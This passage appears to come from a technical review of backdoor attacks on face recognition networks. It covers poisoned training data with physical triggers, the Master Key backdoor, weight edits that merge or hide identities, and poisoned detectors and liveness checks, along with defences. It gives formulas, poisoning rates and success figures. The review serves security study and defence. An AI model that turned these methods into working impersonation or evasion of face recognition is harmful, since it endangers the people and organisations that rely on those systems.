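Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker with less control. They added their ten volunteers to a set of 65 public figures, chose one of the public figures as the target, and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' pictures. The sunglasses still succeeded every time, the bandana and tattoos in at least 97% of cases, the dots in 85% and the white tape in 68%. In another test, networks poisoned with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones, so an attacker would not need to take photographs. But the people who wore the objects in the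 tests had also worn them in the poisoned photographs. Chen and colleagues' smaller test, which kept the wearer out of training, is better evidence that a stranger could use the trigger.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) applied physical transformations to the poisoned images so that the trigger would still work when photographed, much as Brown and colleagues did with the toaster patch. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, physical triggers succeeded 82% of the time with these transformations and less than 11% of the time without them.

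### Make-up and other recent triggers

Tape and stickers look odd on a face, so researchers later tried less conspicuous triggers. In *Backdoors hidden in facial features*, Xue, He and colleagues used specially designed marks on the eyebrows or beard. Sun and colleagues used make-up. They trained an image generator on 2,719 pictures of people with make-up and 1,115 without, so that it could copy the make-up style of one face onto another. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the made-up faces passed as the target in 96.0% of cases when the dataset contained 62 people and 99.8% when it contained 270. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

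The generator chose among several make-up styles during training so that the poisoned pictures would be harder to pick out as a group. Afterwards, the attacker used only the most common style. The full method also updates the generator and replaces the poisoned pictures while the victim's model is still learning. Few attackers could do that, but they may not need to, because the success rates were still 95.4% and 99.7% when Sun and colleagues left the pictures unchanged throughout.

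All of this make-up was digital, so the results don't show how closely a person wearing real make-up would have to reproduce the style.

A trigger can also have two parts. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes networks that named the target in more than 99% of pictures when two triggers appeared together, but in no more than 1.2% when only one did. Someone who happened to wear just one of the two objects would be unlikely to activate the backdoor. Planting this kind of trigger took more control over training, because the attacker inserted poisoned pictures into every batch.

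Other work attacks networks that do something other than name people. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) poisons the training data of a liveness check so that it accepts one kind of fake as a live face. *FIDA* (Zhiyang Chen, 2026) plants subtle triggers in a network that learns to represent faces from unlabelled pictures. Some defences look for inputs whose features are unusually stable, so *FIDA* adds a term to the training loss that makes the features of triggered faces more sensitive to small disturbances.

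### The people in the training set

Most of these experiments used closed-set recognition. Chen and colleagues' networks chose among 1,283 people, Sun and colleagues' among 62 or 270, and Wenger and colleagues' among 10 or 75. The target was always someone in the training data, because the attacker plants the backdoor by labeling the poisoned pictures with that person's name. A phone's owner normally isn't in the training data, so the attacker has no label to use.

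An open-set system also lacks the last layer, which produces the class scores. When Chen and colleagues poisoned VGG-Face, they retrained only that layer, so it held the whole backdoor. If an engineer removed the layer and compared the features directly, the glasses would have no more effect than before the attack.

DeepID is a harder case because the poisoned pictures influenced every layer. Its features for a stranger in the purple sunglasses may well have moved towards those of the target, but that would bring the stranger no closer to the owner of some other phone. In the experiment with Swedish traffic signs, the trigger still disturbed the network after Gu and colleagues had replaced its last layers, but disturbing an embedding is more likely to lock the owner out than to let a stranger in.

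*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* tested the objection. Backdoor methods designed for closed sets worked on simple classification but performed poorly on open-set face recognition, so the researchers had to design a new training loss to plant a backdoor there. Attacks built for open-set systems therefore start from the embeddings instead of the labels.

The closed-set results are more relevant to the setting Chen and colleagues had in mind, where a company replaces its badges with a network trained to recognise its own staff. In that setting, an attacker can impersonate an employee who has access to most rooms, and an insider may be able to add pictures to the training data.

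## Altered models that match the wrong people: the Master Key backdoor and weight editing

An attacker who supplies the network, as in *BadNets*, or edits one that is already trained can change how it compares two faces, so they don't need a label for the person they want to impersonate.

### A face that matches everyone

In the Master Key backdoor of Guo and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole training process, as a dishonest training service could. The network they attacked compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person. An extractor turns each picture into a list of 1,792 features. The network subtracts one list from the other, drops the minus signs, and passes the differences through two more layers, which return a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match.

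Such a network learns from pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person and half showing different people. The attacker picks a share of the pairs at random, replaces one photograph in each with a picture of the attacker, and labels the pair "match". Training then minimises the usual loss over both kinds of pair:

minimise over θ: − Σ [ t · log f(X, Y) + (1 − t) · log(1 − f(X, Y)) ] over clean pairs − Σ log f(M, Y) over poisoned pairs

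Here θ is the network's weights, f is its output, t is 1 if X and Y show the same person and 0 otherwise, and M is a photograph of the attacker. The other face, Y, varies across the poisoned pairs while the label stays the same, so the network learns to match the attacker with anyone, including people who enrol years later.

The last two layers receive only the differences between the two pictures' features, so they probably recognise the attacker because some of the attacker's features have unusual values. If the attacker has a 9 where nearly everyone else has between 0 and 2, the difference with nearly any other person is at least 7, and the network can learn to treat that as a match.

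Three of the researchers took turns as the attacker. Each supplied ten photographs for the poisoned pairs and three new ones for the test, taken with different cameras and in different light. The training data came from VGGFace2, a collection of nearly three million photographs of 8,077 people, none of whom appeared in the test data. The researchers compared each new photograph with one picture of each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection. The ranges in the table cover all three attackers.

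| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Attacker accepted, one attempt | Attacker accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.51% | 0.55% to 1.78% | 1.52% to 2.68% |
| 1% | 93.46% to 94.29% | 56.14% to 79.30% | 83.80% to 86.23% |
| 2% | 93.14% to 94.26% | 81.79% to 97.33% | 94.73% to 98.69% |
| 3% | 93.15% to 94.36% | 85.11% to 98.23% | 98.93% to 99.14% |

The lowest success rate at 3% came from a side-view photograph, while most of that attacker's training photographs showed the face from the front. In a second test, on single frames from YouTube videos, one attacker got in on the first attempt in 91.45% to 98.93% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary pairs in that test was 85.71%, compared with 85.9% without poisoning.

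The training set contained more than 20 million pairs, so at a poisoning rate of 3%, the attacker's ten photographs appeared in over 600,000 of them. Someone who can only slip a few pictures into a collection couldn't do this.

Guo and colleagues' unpoisoned network was also weak, misjudging about one ordinary pair in eighteen. The network that Zehavi and colleagues attacked was 99.35% accurate on the same collection. A customer comparing products might have rejected Guo and colleagues' network for its lower accuracy alone.

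To save computing time, Guo and colleagues left an already trained extractor unchanged and trained only the last two layers, so those layers hold the entire backdoor. Like the glasses backdoor in VGG-Face, the master key would stop working if an engineer removed these layers and compared the extractor's features directly. A later study found that master-key attacks do badly on modern extractors.

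The network gives the same answer whichever of the two pictures comes first, so if an attacker enrolled in the same system, anyone could match the attacker's record.

Guo and colleagues suggest that other people might use the key by holding up a photograph of the attacker's face, and leave this for future work. Liveness checks are designed to stop people from using photographs this way.

### A trigger for faces the network has never seen

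Other people can use the backdoor as easily as the attacker only if the network responds to something they can wear. Closed-set backdoors do poorly on open-set recognition, so *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, by Voth, Dane and colleagues, replaces the ordinary training loss with Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. The paper tests this loss with physical and digital triggers on several face recognition networks.

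An earlier version appears in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), a bachelor's thesis by one of the same researchers. The thesis divides the loss into two parts. One keeps the network's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when it is present.

In an open-set system, the embedding must still separate people the network has never seen, but it must also move to a place the attacker chose when the trigger appears. These aims conflict because a good extractor has learned to give one person nearly the same embedding with and without glasses. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) describes the same conflict and proposes looking for such backdoors by comparing a suspect network with a reference network.

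The attack is highly effective, according to the thesis. It requires more control than data poisoning because the attacker has to change the loss itself, which means running the training or supplying the finished network. If the trigger maps every wearer to the same place in the embedding space, the result is an all-to-one attack rather than a master key.

### Changing the weights without training

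An attacker can also change a trained network's weights directly. Dumford and Scheirer (2018) did this by trial and error in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*. They imagined an intruder who has already broken into the computer that runs the network and wants it to accept a specific impostor as a specific enrolled user.

Their program added random amounts to 1% of the weights in the first layer of a ResNet-50 and tested the result on about 10,000 pictures. It kept the version that accepted the impostor most often, as long as accuracy on everyone else fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, then tried another random set of weights. A couple of hundred rounds took 12 to 18 hours. The researchers tried 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 rounds for each. In 15% of the pairs, the altered network accepted the impostor at least 40% of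 the time, and a few networks reached 75%.

Zehavi and colleagues replaced this search with a single calculation. It changes only the last layer of the extractor, a matrix W that turns the features h from the layer before into the embedding e:

e = W h

The attacker needs access to the weights and some photographs of the people involved, but not the training data, gradients or a list of who will enrol. Engineers often adapt a public network by retraining only its last layer, so an attacker could download a network, edit that layer and publish the result as an improved version.

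The edit either makes the network confuse two chosen people or stops it from recognising a particular person. Neither form uses a trigger such as glasses, which is useful to an attacker at a border crossing, where an officer may ask travellers to take their glasses off.

### Merging two people

Both forms work by deleting one direction from every embedding. If u is an arrow of length 1, deleting its direction means subtracting whatever part of the embedding lies along it:

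P e = e − (e · u) u

To merge two people, the attacker first averages the embeddings of each person's photographs, which gives the centre of that person's cone. Suppose, in a space of three numbers instead of 512, that the centres are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.36, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 tells the two people apart. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The difference between the centres is (0.8, 0, −0.8). Scaled to length 1, it gives u = (0.707, 0, −0.707).
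2. The first centre extends 0.566 along u. Subtracting 0.566 × u, which is (0.4, 0, −0.4), leaves (0.4, 0.6, 0.4).
3. The second centre extends −0.566 along u. Subtracting −0.566 × u adds (0.4, 0, −0.4), which also leaves (0.4, 0.6, 0.4).

The centres now coincide, with a cosine of 1, because the two people differed only along the deleted direction. In this example, the edit replaces the first and third numbers of every embedding with their average.

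The attacker doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each new picture. Deleting a direction is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix P, so the attacker multiplies once and stores the result in place of the old layer:

W′ = P W

The new matrix has the same size as the old one, and the network has no additional layer that might attract attention.

The edit also removes the same direction from other people's embeddings. In three dimensions, this has a large effect. A third person's embedding at (0, 1, 0) doesn't change, but its cosine with the first person's rises from 0.60 to 0.73, enough for a false match at a threshold of 0.7. With 512 numbers, an embedding has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction, so a cosine of 0.700 between two photographs of an uninvolved person would typically fall to 0.699.

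The two merged people are affected much more. Their centres get shorter, while the differences between individual photographs stay about the same size, so the photographs spread over a wider angle. If the two centres were originally at right angles, as they nearly are for most pairs of people, each shrinks to about 0.71 of its length, and the gap between 1 and the cosine of two photographs of the same person doubles. A cosine of 0.80 would drop to 0.60, which could make the photographs fail to match.

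Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the embeddings along the merged centre until the centre has its old length again. Here the factor is about 1.41, which brings the cosine back up to about 0.78. The stretch is another multiplication by a fixed matrix, so W′ can include it too. A larger factor would make the merged pair match more reliably but would distort other people's embeddings more.

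The confusion works in both directions. Either person can pass as the other, for example by using the other's passport.

### Making one person unrecognisable

To stop the network from recognising somebody, the attacker deletes the direction of that person's centre. Suppose the centre is (0, 0, 1) and three photographs of the person give (0.1, 0, 1), (−0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1). Any two of them have a cosine of at least 0.98, because the third number is much larger than the others. Deleting it leaves (0.1, 0, 0), (−0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). These vectors are very short, but length doesn't affect the cosine. The first two point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and the third is at right angles to both.

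After the edit, only the small variation between photographs remains, such as a change of pose or light. These leftovers point in almost random directions, and with 512 numbers per photograph, most pairs are nearly at right angles, so their similarity falls below any sensible threshold. The system then treats each photograph of this person as a new person. They could walk past a camera that looks for wanted people without being recognised, or appear on several street cameras without the system linking the sightings. The edit can't unlock anything, and it would stop this person from unlocking their own phone with their face.

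### How well the edits worked

Zehavi and colleagues tested both edits on two versions of FaceNet, a widely used extractor, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on a collection called CASIA-WebFace. They ran 100 attacks on randomly chosen people in each setting. SLLFW is the harder version of LFW, in which the pairs of different people look alike.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy before editing | One person unrecognisable: accuracy | One person unrecognisable: success | Two people merged: accuracy | Two people merged: success |
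|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

The success rate is the share of photograph pairs that the network misjudged as the attacker wanted. Accuracy for everyone else never fell by more than 0.19 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the edit.

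Merging did much worse on SLLFW because a system tuned on lookalikes uses a stricter threshold, and more of the widened, merged pairs fail to reach it. The stricter threshold also makes it slightly easier to hide someone. An operator could therefore weaken the merging attack by choosing the threshold on difficult pairs, though this would cause more false rejections.

After the edit, photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time, and three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities matched at least 98.14% of the time. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that people who look very different would be the hardest to merge. The feature vectors of dissimilar people may start out closer to right angles, which suits the stretch best, but four pairs are too few to establish that.

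Several attackers could edit the same network one after another without knowing about each other, because each edit uses up only one of 512 directions. After ten edits that each hid a different celebrity, every edit still succeeded at least 96.39% of the time, and accuracy on other people had fallen from 99.35% to 98.87%. Retraining the network to add a new backdoor, by contrast, would tend to erase the old ones.

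In their own comparison, Zehavi and colleagues put the average success rate of Dumford and Scheirer's random search at about 37%, against 94.82% for merging in the most similar setting. The two studies used different networks, and Dumford and Scheirer compared each picture with the average of a person's enrolled pictures, so the editing method doesn't explain the whole gap.

All the figures in the table come from FaceNet, and other extractors may be less suitable for the attack. Its geometry depends on people's embeddings spreading in all directions. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that in several leading networks the embeddings lie close to a space with fewer dimensions, which makes both forms of the attack less effective.

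A simple calculation suggests one reason. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. If the embeddings effectively used only 16 dimensions, the typical value would be 0.25, so what remains of a hidden person's embedding would reach the threshold by chance more often. Deleting one of 16 directions would also remove far more of the information that distinguishes other people.

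This protection is a side effect of how the networks turned out, and nobody designed it to withstand an attacker. Bowditch and colleagues call it a weak defence and propose a way for the attacker to overcome it, so an operator shouldn't rely on it.

The merging edit also needs photographs of both people before the network goes into use. To open a stranger's phone this way, an attacker would need pictures of the owner and a way to replace the network on that phone. The attacker would have to make another edit for each further victim, so the method is poorly suited to making a master key.

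### Detecting an edited layer

Many backdoor defences search for a trigger, but here there is none. An operator can instead check whether the model file has changed by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of the original. Dumford and Scheirer recommend this check against attacks on systems already in use, but note that an intruder with enough control over the computer could redirect it to a saved copy of the original file.

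A hash is less helpful when the attacker supplies the network. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a paper on work in progress, point out that a legitimately adapted network has no earlier hash to match. An attacker could also time the edit to coincide with an update. Even when the hash reveals a change, it doesn't show which people the change affects.

One sign of the edit is a drop in the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Training is noisy enough that FaceNet's last layer should use all 512, but deleting one leaves 511. In the three-number example, the first and third numbers of every embedding became equal, which is easy to notice. Zehavi and colleagues confirmed that checking the rank exposes their edit, but they also showed that an attacker can restore the full rank without undoing the attack, so a normal rank doesn't prove the layer is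 unedited.

Khan and colleagues check for the edit by comparing two layers of the network. The edit changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers still separate two people whom it has merged. They measure the cosine distance between two photographs at the last non-linear layer before the edited one and again at the final embedding, and look for a mismatch. The distance at the earlier layer was enough on its own to distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99% accuracy, which makes it a useful check on the final embedding.

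To put the two distances on the same scale, the defender takes 64 ordinary pairs showing the same person and 64 showing different people, and fits a bell curve to each group's distances at each layer. For a new pair, the height of each curve at the measured distance shows how well the pair fits that group. The check combines the two heights into a ratio for each layer and compares the results:

r = p_different / ( p_same + p_different )

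Δ = | r_last − r_earlier |

Suppose the earlier layer gives a merged pair heights of 0.02 for "same" and 2.0 for "different", so r is 0.99. The final layer gives 1.9 and 0.1, so r is 0.05. The difference, Δ, is 0.94, so a check with a limit of 0.8 flags the pair. When the layers agree, Δ is close to 0. The defender sets the limit using only ordinary pairs and doesn't need a clean copy of the network.

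Khan and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 copies of FaceNet altered to merge one pair of people, and on another 1,000 altered to make four people unrecognisable. With the limit set so that the check wrongly flagged one ordinary comparison in 1,000, it caught 95.6% of comparisons involving merged people and 92.0% of those involving unrecognisable people. At one false alarm in 10,000, it caught 92.5% of comparisons involving merged people. A border gate that handles 10,000 honest travellers a day would have about ten false alarms at the first setting and one at the second.

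Hidden people are harder to detect because the edit separates some of their photographs much less than others, and for those photographs the two layers' outputs differ too little. The check also gets worse as the number of edits in one network grows. That is little help to an attacker who merges pairs, because merging 40 pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 99.8% to 89.8%, which an operator would notice. Hiding 40 people lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

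The attack may also be harder to detect when the two people look alike, because the earlier layer may not clearly distinguish them. The celebrity pairs that gave high success rates are therefore among the easiest to detect, and an attacker who can choose whom to impersonate would do better to pick someone with a similar face.

For this check, the system only has to store a few extra kilobytes of features for each enrolled picture and make one more comparison at verification. The check doesn't depend on the rank of the matrix, so it should also work against the version of the edit that restores the rank. It might also expose the Master Key backdoor, since Guo and colleagues left their extractor unchanged and its features would still distinguish the attacker from the victim. But the check depends on the earlier layers being unaltered. Dumford and Scheirer's random search altered the first layer,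 and after a change there both measurements would carry the same error.

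## One altered component in a complete face recognition system

An altered extractor receives only the faces that get through the detector, the alignment step and the liveness check. In most of the attacks on extractors, the researchers skipped these stages and fed cropped faces straight into one network.

Le Roux and colleagues, who work at the technology company Thales and the French research institute Inria, tested the whole chain in a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. They combined two detectors, two liveness networks and five extractors into 20 different systems and tried 15 attack scenarios on them. In all but one scenario, a single network contained a backdoor and the others were clean. (The exception was FIBA, the printed mask that needs no altered network.)

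The main aim was an all-to-one attack in which an insider enrols while carrying the trigger. The test used 2,048 photographs of 256 people, which give 2,088,960 pairs of photographs showing different people. The researchers added the triggers to the full photographs, so every component had to process them.

### A detector that finds false or tilted faces

A face generation attack is one of two ways to poison a detector's training data. The attacker adds a 64 by 64 pixel square of random noise with a blue border to training pictures and labels the square as a face. The trained detector then reports a face wherever the square appears, and the system crops the square, aligns it and computes an embedding as it would for a person. If an insider has enrolled with the same square, the enrolled crop and the new one are almost identical, which is presumably why even a clean extractor matches them.

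A square of noise used in place of a face is very close to the face-unlock example, but this square matches only a record that somebody made with it.

In a landmark shift attack, which the same group introduced in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), the trigger lies on a real face. The poisoned labels rotate the positions of the eyes and other landmarks by 30 degrees. When the trigger is present, the trained detector outputs these rotated positions, so the alignment step's correction tilts an upright face. The liveness network and the extractor were trained on upright faces and respond unpredictably to tilted ones. Le Roux and colleagues found that tilted faces of different people often produced similar embeddings.

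In tests of the detectors alone, the attacks had success rates of up to 99.3% for false faces and up to 99.6% for shifted landmarks. The detectors still found ordinary faces about as well as clean detectors did. The poisoning rate was 10% for small triggers and 5% for triggers that covered the whole square or face.

### An extractor poisoned through its training labels

Le Roux and colleagues attacked open-set extractors using only poisoned pictures, whereas the earlier attack by Voth, Dane and colleagues required control over the training loss. They stamped a trigger on random faces and labelled them all as one identity, t, from the training data. The label serves only to make the extractor give triggered faces similar representations, so nobody has to impersonate t later.

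This works because engineers usually train an extractor with a temporary extra layer that stores one direction for each identity in the training data. In one common form, the loss for a picture labelled t is:

ℓ = − log [ exp( s · cos(φₜ + m) ) / ( exp( s · cos(φₜ + m) ) + Σ exp( s · cos φⱼ ) ) ]

Here φₜ is the angle between the picture's embedding and the direction for t, the sum runs over the angles φⱼ to all other identities, and s is a scaling constant. If the margin m is 30 degrees, an embedding 40 degrees from the right direction scores as if it were 70 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it closer even after the right direction is its closest match.

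Suppose training brings every triggered face within 20 degrees of the direction for t. Any two of them are then at most 40 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least about 0.77. Engineers discard the temporary layer after training, but the extractor still maps triggered faces to the same region. The backdoor therefore survives, unlike the one in VGG-Face.

When tested alone, all five extractor designs matched triggered faces of different people at or close to 100% of the time. A small patch was much less effective when it was stamped only on one identity's own pictures, which left the labels correct. With a patch used this way, MobileFaceNet, a compact extractor, never matched more than 3.5% of pairs.

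The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate for the relabelled patch on MobileFaceNet. At 0.0005, or 500 pictures per million, the attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on each of seven test sets. At 0.0001, it succeeded only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time. Training used batches of 1,024 pictures, so the higher rate put a poisoned picture in about every second batch and the lower rate in about every tenth. Le Roux and colleagues think that the network forgets the trigger if poisoned batches are too far apart. If so, the minimum effective rate depends on the batch size, so it is not a general safety limit.

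They nevertheless recommend large training sets with a cap on the number of pictures per identity. All the poisoned pictures carry one person's label, so a cap of 100 pictures per identity in a collection of a million would limit the poisoning rate to 0.0001.

### The survival rate

To measure how often a trigger gets through the complete system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply the results of the three networks:

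survival rate = AP(detector) × FAR(liveness check) × FAR(extractor)

AP is average precision, a score for how reliably the detector finds faces with the trigger. The middle term is the share of those faces that the liveness check accepts. The last term is the share of pairs of different people that the extractor matches, counting only faces that were detected and passed the liveness check.

In one system, the researchers poisoned the extractor with a trigger that covers the whole face, a faint wave of lighter and darker stripes. Multiplying the trigger's success rates at the detector, the liveness check and the extractor gives an overall rate of 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953, or about 71%. With a patch of noise 15 pixels wide in the corner of the face, the overall rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20%. The patch did slightly better than the wave at the detector and the extractor, but the liveness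 check stopped about four out of five patched faces.

The formula includes only the attacker's pass through the detector and the liveness check, so it gives the attacker's chances once the insider has enrolled. The insider's face had to pass both stages too. If the insider and the attacker each had one attempt, and the attempts were independent, the wave would work about 53% of the time and the patch about 4%. In practice, an insider may be able to keep trying until enrolment succeeds.

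The table gives the results for the system built from the MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet liveness network and MobileFaceNet. The wave triggers use α = 0.3, and the other triggers are opaque.

| Altered network | Trigger | Detector's score | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, false face | Noise square | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Detector, false face | Wave in a square | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
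| Detector, shifted landmarks | Blue square | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | Noise patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | Noise patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
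| None (FIBA) | Printed-style mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Backdoors in the detector had the highest survival rate, higher than those in the extractor, which makes the final comparison. Most work on face recognition backdoors had ignored the detector.

### Why small patches fail the liveness check

A liveness network learns to recognise traces of paper and screens, such as unusual texture, colour or reflections. If the attacker has poisoned only the extractor, the liveness network has not been trained to ignore the trigger. A hard-edged square of random pixels has a texture that no live face has, so the network probably treats it as a sign of a fake. The smooth wave leaves more of the skin's texture intact, and nearly four times as many faces pass with the wave as with the square.

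Le Roux and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other results fit it. The trigger's size made little difference, since faces with a mask-sized trigger passed 20.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as faces with the small patch. The other liveness network, MobileNetV2, accepted 21.4% of faces with the patch and 75.2% with the wave. Without any trigger, AENet appears to have accepted about 96% of the same live faces. (The study heads that column as a rejection rate, but the figures only make sense as acceptances.)

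The landmark attack depended much more on the choice of liveness network. AENet accepted 97.6% of the tilted faces with the wave, while MobileNetV2 accepted 1.6%. Replacing AENet with MobileNetV2 therefore cut the attack's survival rate from 93.4% to 0.9%. The survival rate of the false-face attack with a wave hardly changed, at 73.5%. An operator can't tell from the 93.4% figure whether a different liveness check would be much safer or no safer.

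A trigger can fail even when the liveness network, AENet, has been poisoned, because the detector and the alignment step change the picture before it reaches the network. AENet accepted fakes with a noise patch 99.9% of the time on its own, but only 43.3% of the time in the complete system. For a trigger computed to excite one particular neuron, the acceptance rate fell from 100% to 7.0%, about the same as for fakes with no trigger, probably because alignment had damaged the trigger's pattern.

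In a small additional test, the researchers added a network before the liveness check to judge picture quality. It let through most of the altered faces, 90.3% of those with the patch and 70.2% of those with the wave. The survival rate for the patch was 51.3%, far above the 19.8% without the quality check. A filter can only remove faces, so something else must have differed between the two tests, and the figures don't isolate the filter's effect.

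### How much of the match comes from the backdoor

A large trigger can make even an unaltered extractor match different people. In the table's row for a poisoned liveness check with the wave, the clean extractor matched 89.6% of pairs of different people. Poisoning the extractor raised this only to 95.3%. The comparison is approximate because one test used photographs of fakes and the other used photographs of live faces.

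A backdoor also made little difference for masks. FIBA's mask matched 97.1% of pairs on a clean extractor, and a similar mask used as a backdoor trigger matched 97.9%. But a backdoor greatly raised the match rate for a small patch. A clean extractor matched 2.9% of pairs with one noise patch, while the poisoned extractor matched 97.8% with another of similar size.

The wave was also less effective against a better extractor. IRSE50, which had the fewest false rejections of the five extractors, matched 21.0% of pairs with the wave when the extractor was clean and 48.0% when it was poisoned.

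Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoor is enough to take over a complete system. Their results support this for some combinations of trigger and network, but survival rates ranged from almost zero to 93.9%. Part of the wave's survival rate would probably remain even if every network were clean. The tables don't include the wave's survival rate on a completely clean system, so they don't show how large that part is.

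### The master key on modern extractors

To do without the insider, the researchers tried to train extractors that would match a triggered face with people who had enrolled normally. In one version they stamped the trigger on random pictures and shuffled the labels. In the other they kept the labels and added a term to the training loss:

λ · (1/nm) · Σ ‖ eᵢ(clean) − eⱼ(triggered) ‖²

This term penalises the distance between each clean embedding and each triggered one in a group of n clean and m triggered pictures. The constant λ sets the term's weight.

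Neither version matched more than 15.2% of pairs when tested on the extractors alone. The 15.2% came from GhostFaceNetV2, the least accurate of the five designs on a standard test, and the other four never exceeded 6.3%.

For geometric reasons, a single embedding can match only a few others, which helps explain the failure. The added term is smallest when the triggered embedding is the average of all the clean ones. With 100 clean embeddings, all at right angles to one another, the cosine between their average and each of them is 0.1, far too low for a match.

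Shuffling the labels also made triggered faces match each other, which an attacker could use. A triggered face could have any label in the training data, so the network probably learned to give all such faces the same embedding, one that favours no identity. On their own, extractors poisoned this way matched at least 95.5% of pairs in an all-to-one test. But in the complete system with MobileFaceNet, the small patch's success rate fell from 100% to 2.4% at the extractor, so this way of planting an all-to-one backdoor is less dependable than labelling the pictures as one identity.

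### Printed squares and a sticky note

The researchers also printed the detector's triggers on white paper and held them up to an ordinary webcam. The false-face pattern worked reliably. Once an insider and an attacker had enrolled and verified with the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%. The landmark trigger was less stable. The detector's output flickered between the correct and the shifted positions, so the researchers did not calculate a rate for it.

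Of the physical tests, this comes closest to a printed square that a system accepts in place of a face, but it still requires a poisoned detector and an enrolled accomplice.

A third test used a beige sticky note as the trigger. The researchers photographed the note 20 times in someone's hand, at different angles. They added cut-outs from these photos to the training pictures, with the same kind of random changes used for the toaster sticker. The poisoned MobileFaceNet matched every pair in the digital test. The researchers then photographed ten people on nine occasions over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs per day.

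When both pictures were taken on the same day, the note worked about 70% of the time. When they were taken on different days, it worked about 20% of the time, a drop that Le Roux and colleagues attribute to changes such as the lighting. The lower figure is more relevant because people normally enrol on one day and return on another. An attacker who made five independent attempts at 20% would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower for attempts made in the same room under the same light, because they would tend to fail together.

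The note also stopped working if someone covered two or more of its sides with a hand, crossed it out, drew a large circle on it, or squeezed it so that light fell on it unevenly. The network seems to have learned to recognize a large beige area with clean edges. An attacker could therefore use another note of the same kind, but would have to hold it carefully.

### A liveness check that accepts a video of the owner

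The survival rate understates the danger of a poisoned liveness check. It measures whether two strangers with the trigger match each other. An attacker could instead show the camera a photograph of the account's owner with the trigger added, without needing an accomplice to enrol. The poisoned check accepts the photograph as live, and a clean extractor correctly recognises the owner.

*A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes a backdoor built for this purpose by the researchers who had also made the Master Key backdoor. They attacked a network that uses 50 frames of video to classify whether the camera is filming a live person or a replayed recording.

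Their trigger is a flicker in the blue part of the picture, because people are less sensitive to blue than to red or green. In frame j, the attacker multiplies every pixel's blue value by:

(1 − Δ) + Δ · cos( 2π(j − 1) / T )

Δ is the strength and T is the length of the cycle in frames. With T = 2 and Δ = 0.07, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 0.86, so a blue value of 100 drops to 86 in every other frame. The researchers judged this flicker invisible. They poisoned the training videos at that strength and used up to Δ = 0.3 in the attack. At Δ = 0.3, the same blue value drops to 40 in every other frame.

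This is a clean-label attack that changes only videos of live people, so training again does little to make the network learn the trigger. To get around this, the attacker trains a separate network on the same data and poisons the live videos that are hardest for that network to classify. The attacker can also alter these videos slightly to suppress the ordinary signs of a live face.

The table shows how often the poisoned network accepted replayed videos with the flicker at Δ = 0.3. The left column gives percentages of the live videos only, and 30% of the live videos is about 8% of the whole training set.

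| Live videos poisoned | Chosen at random | Hardest to classify | Hardest, with live signs suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.41% | 5.20% | 5.70% |
| 20% | 4.97% | 48.21% | 25.28% |
| 30% | 4.90% | 79.18% | 99.35% |
| 40% | 6.84% | 97.61% | 98.81% |
| 50% | 27.21% | 100% | 99.06% |

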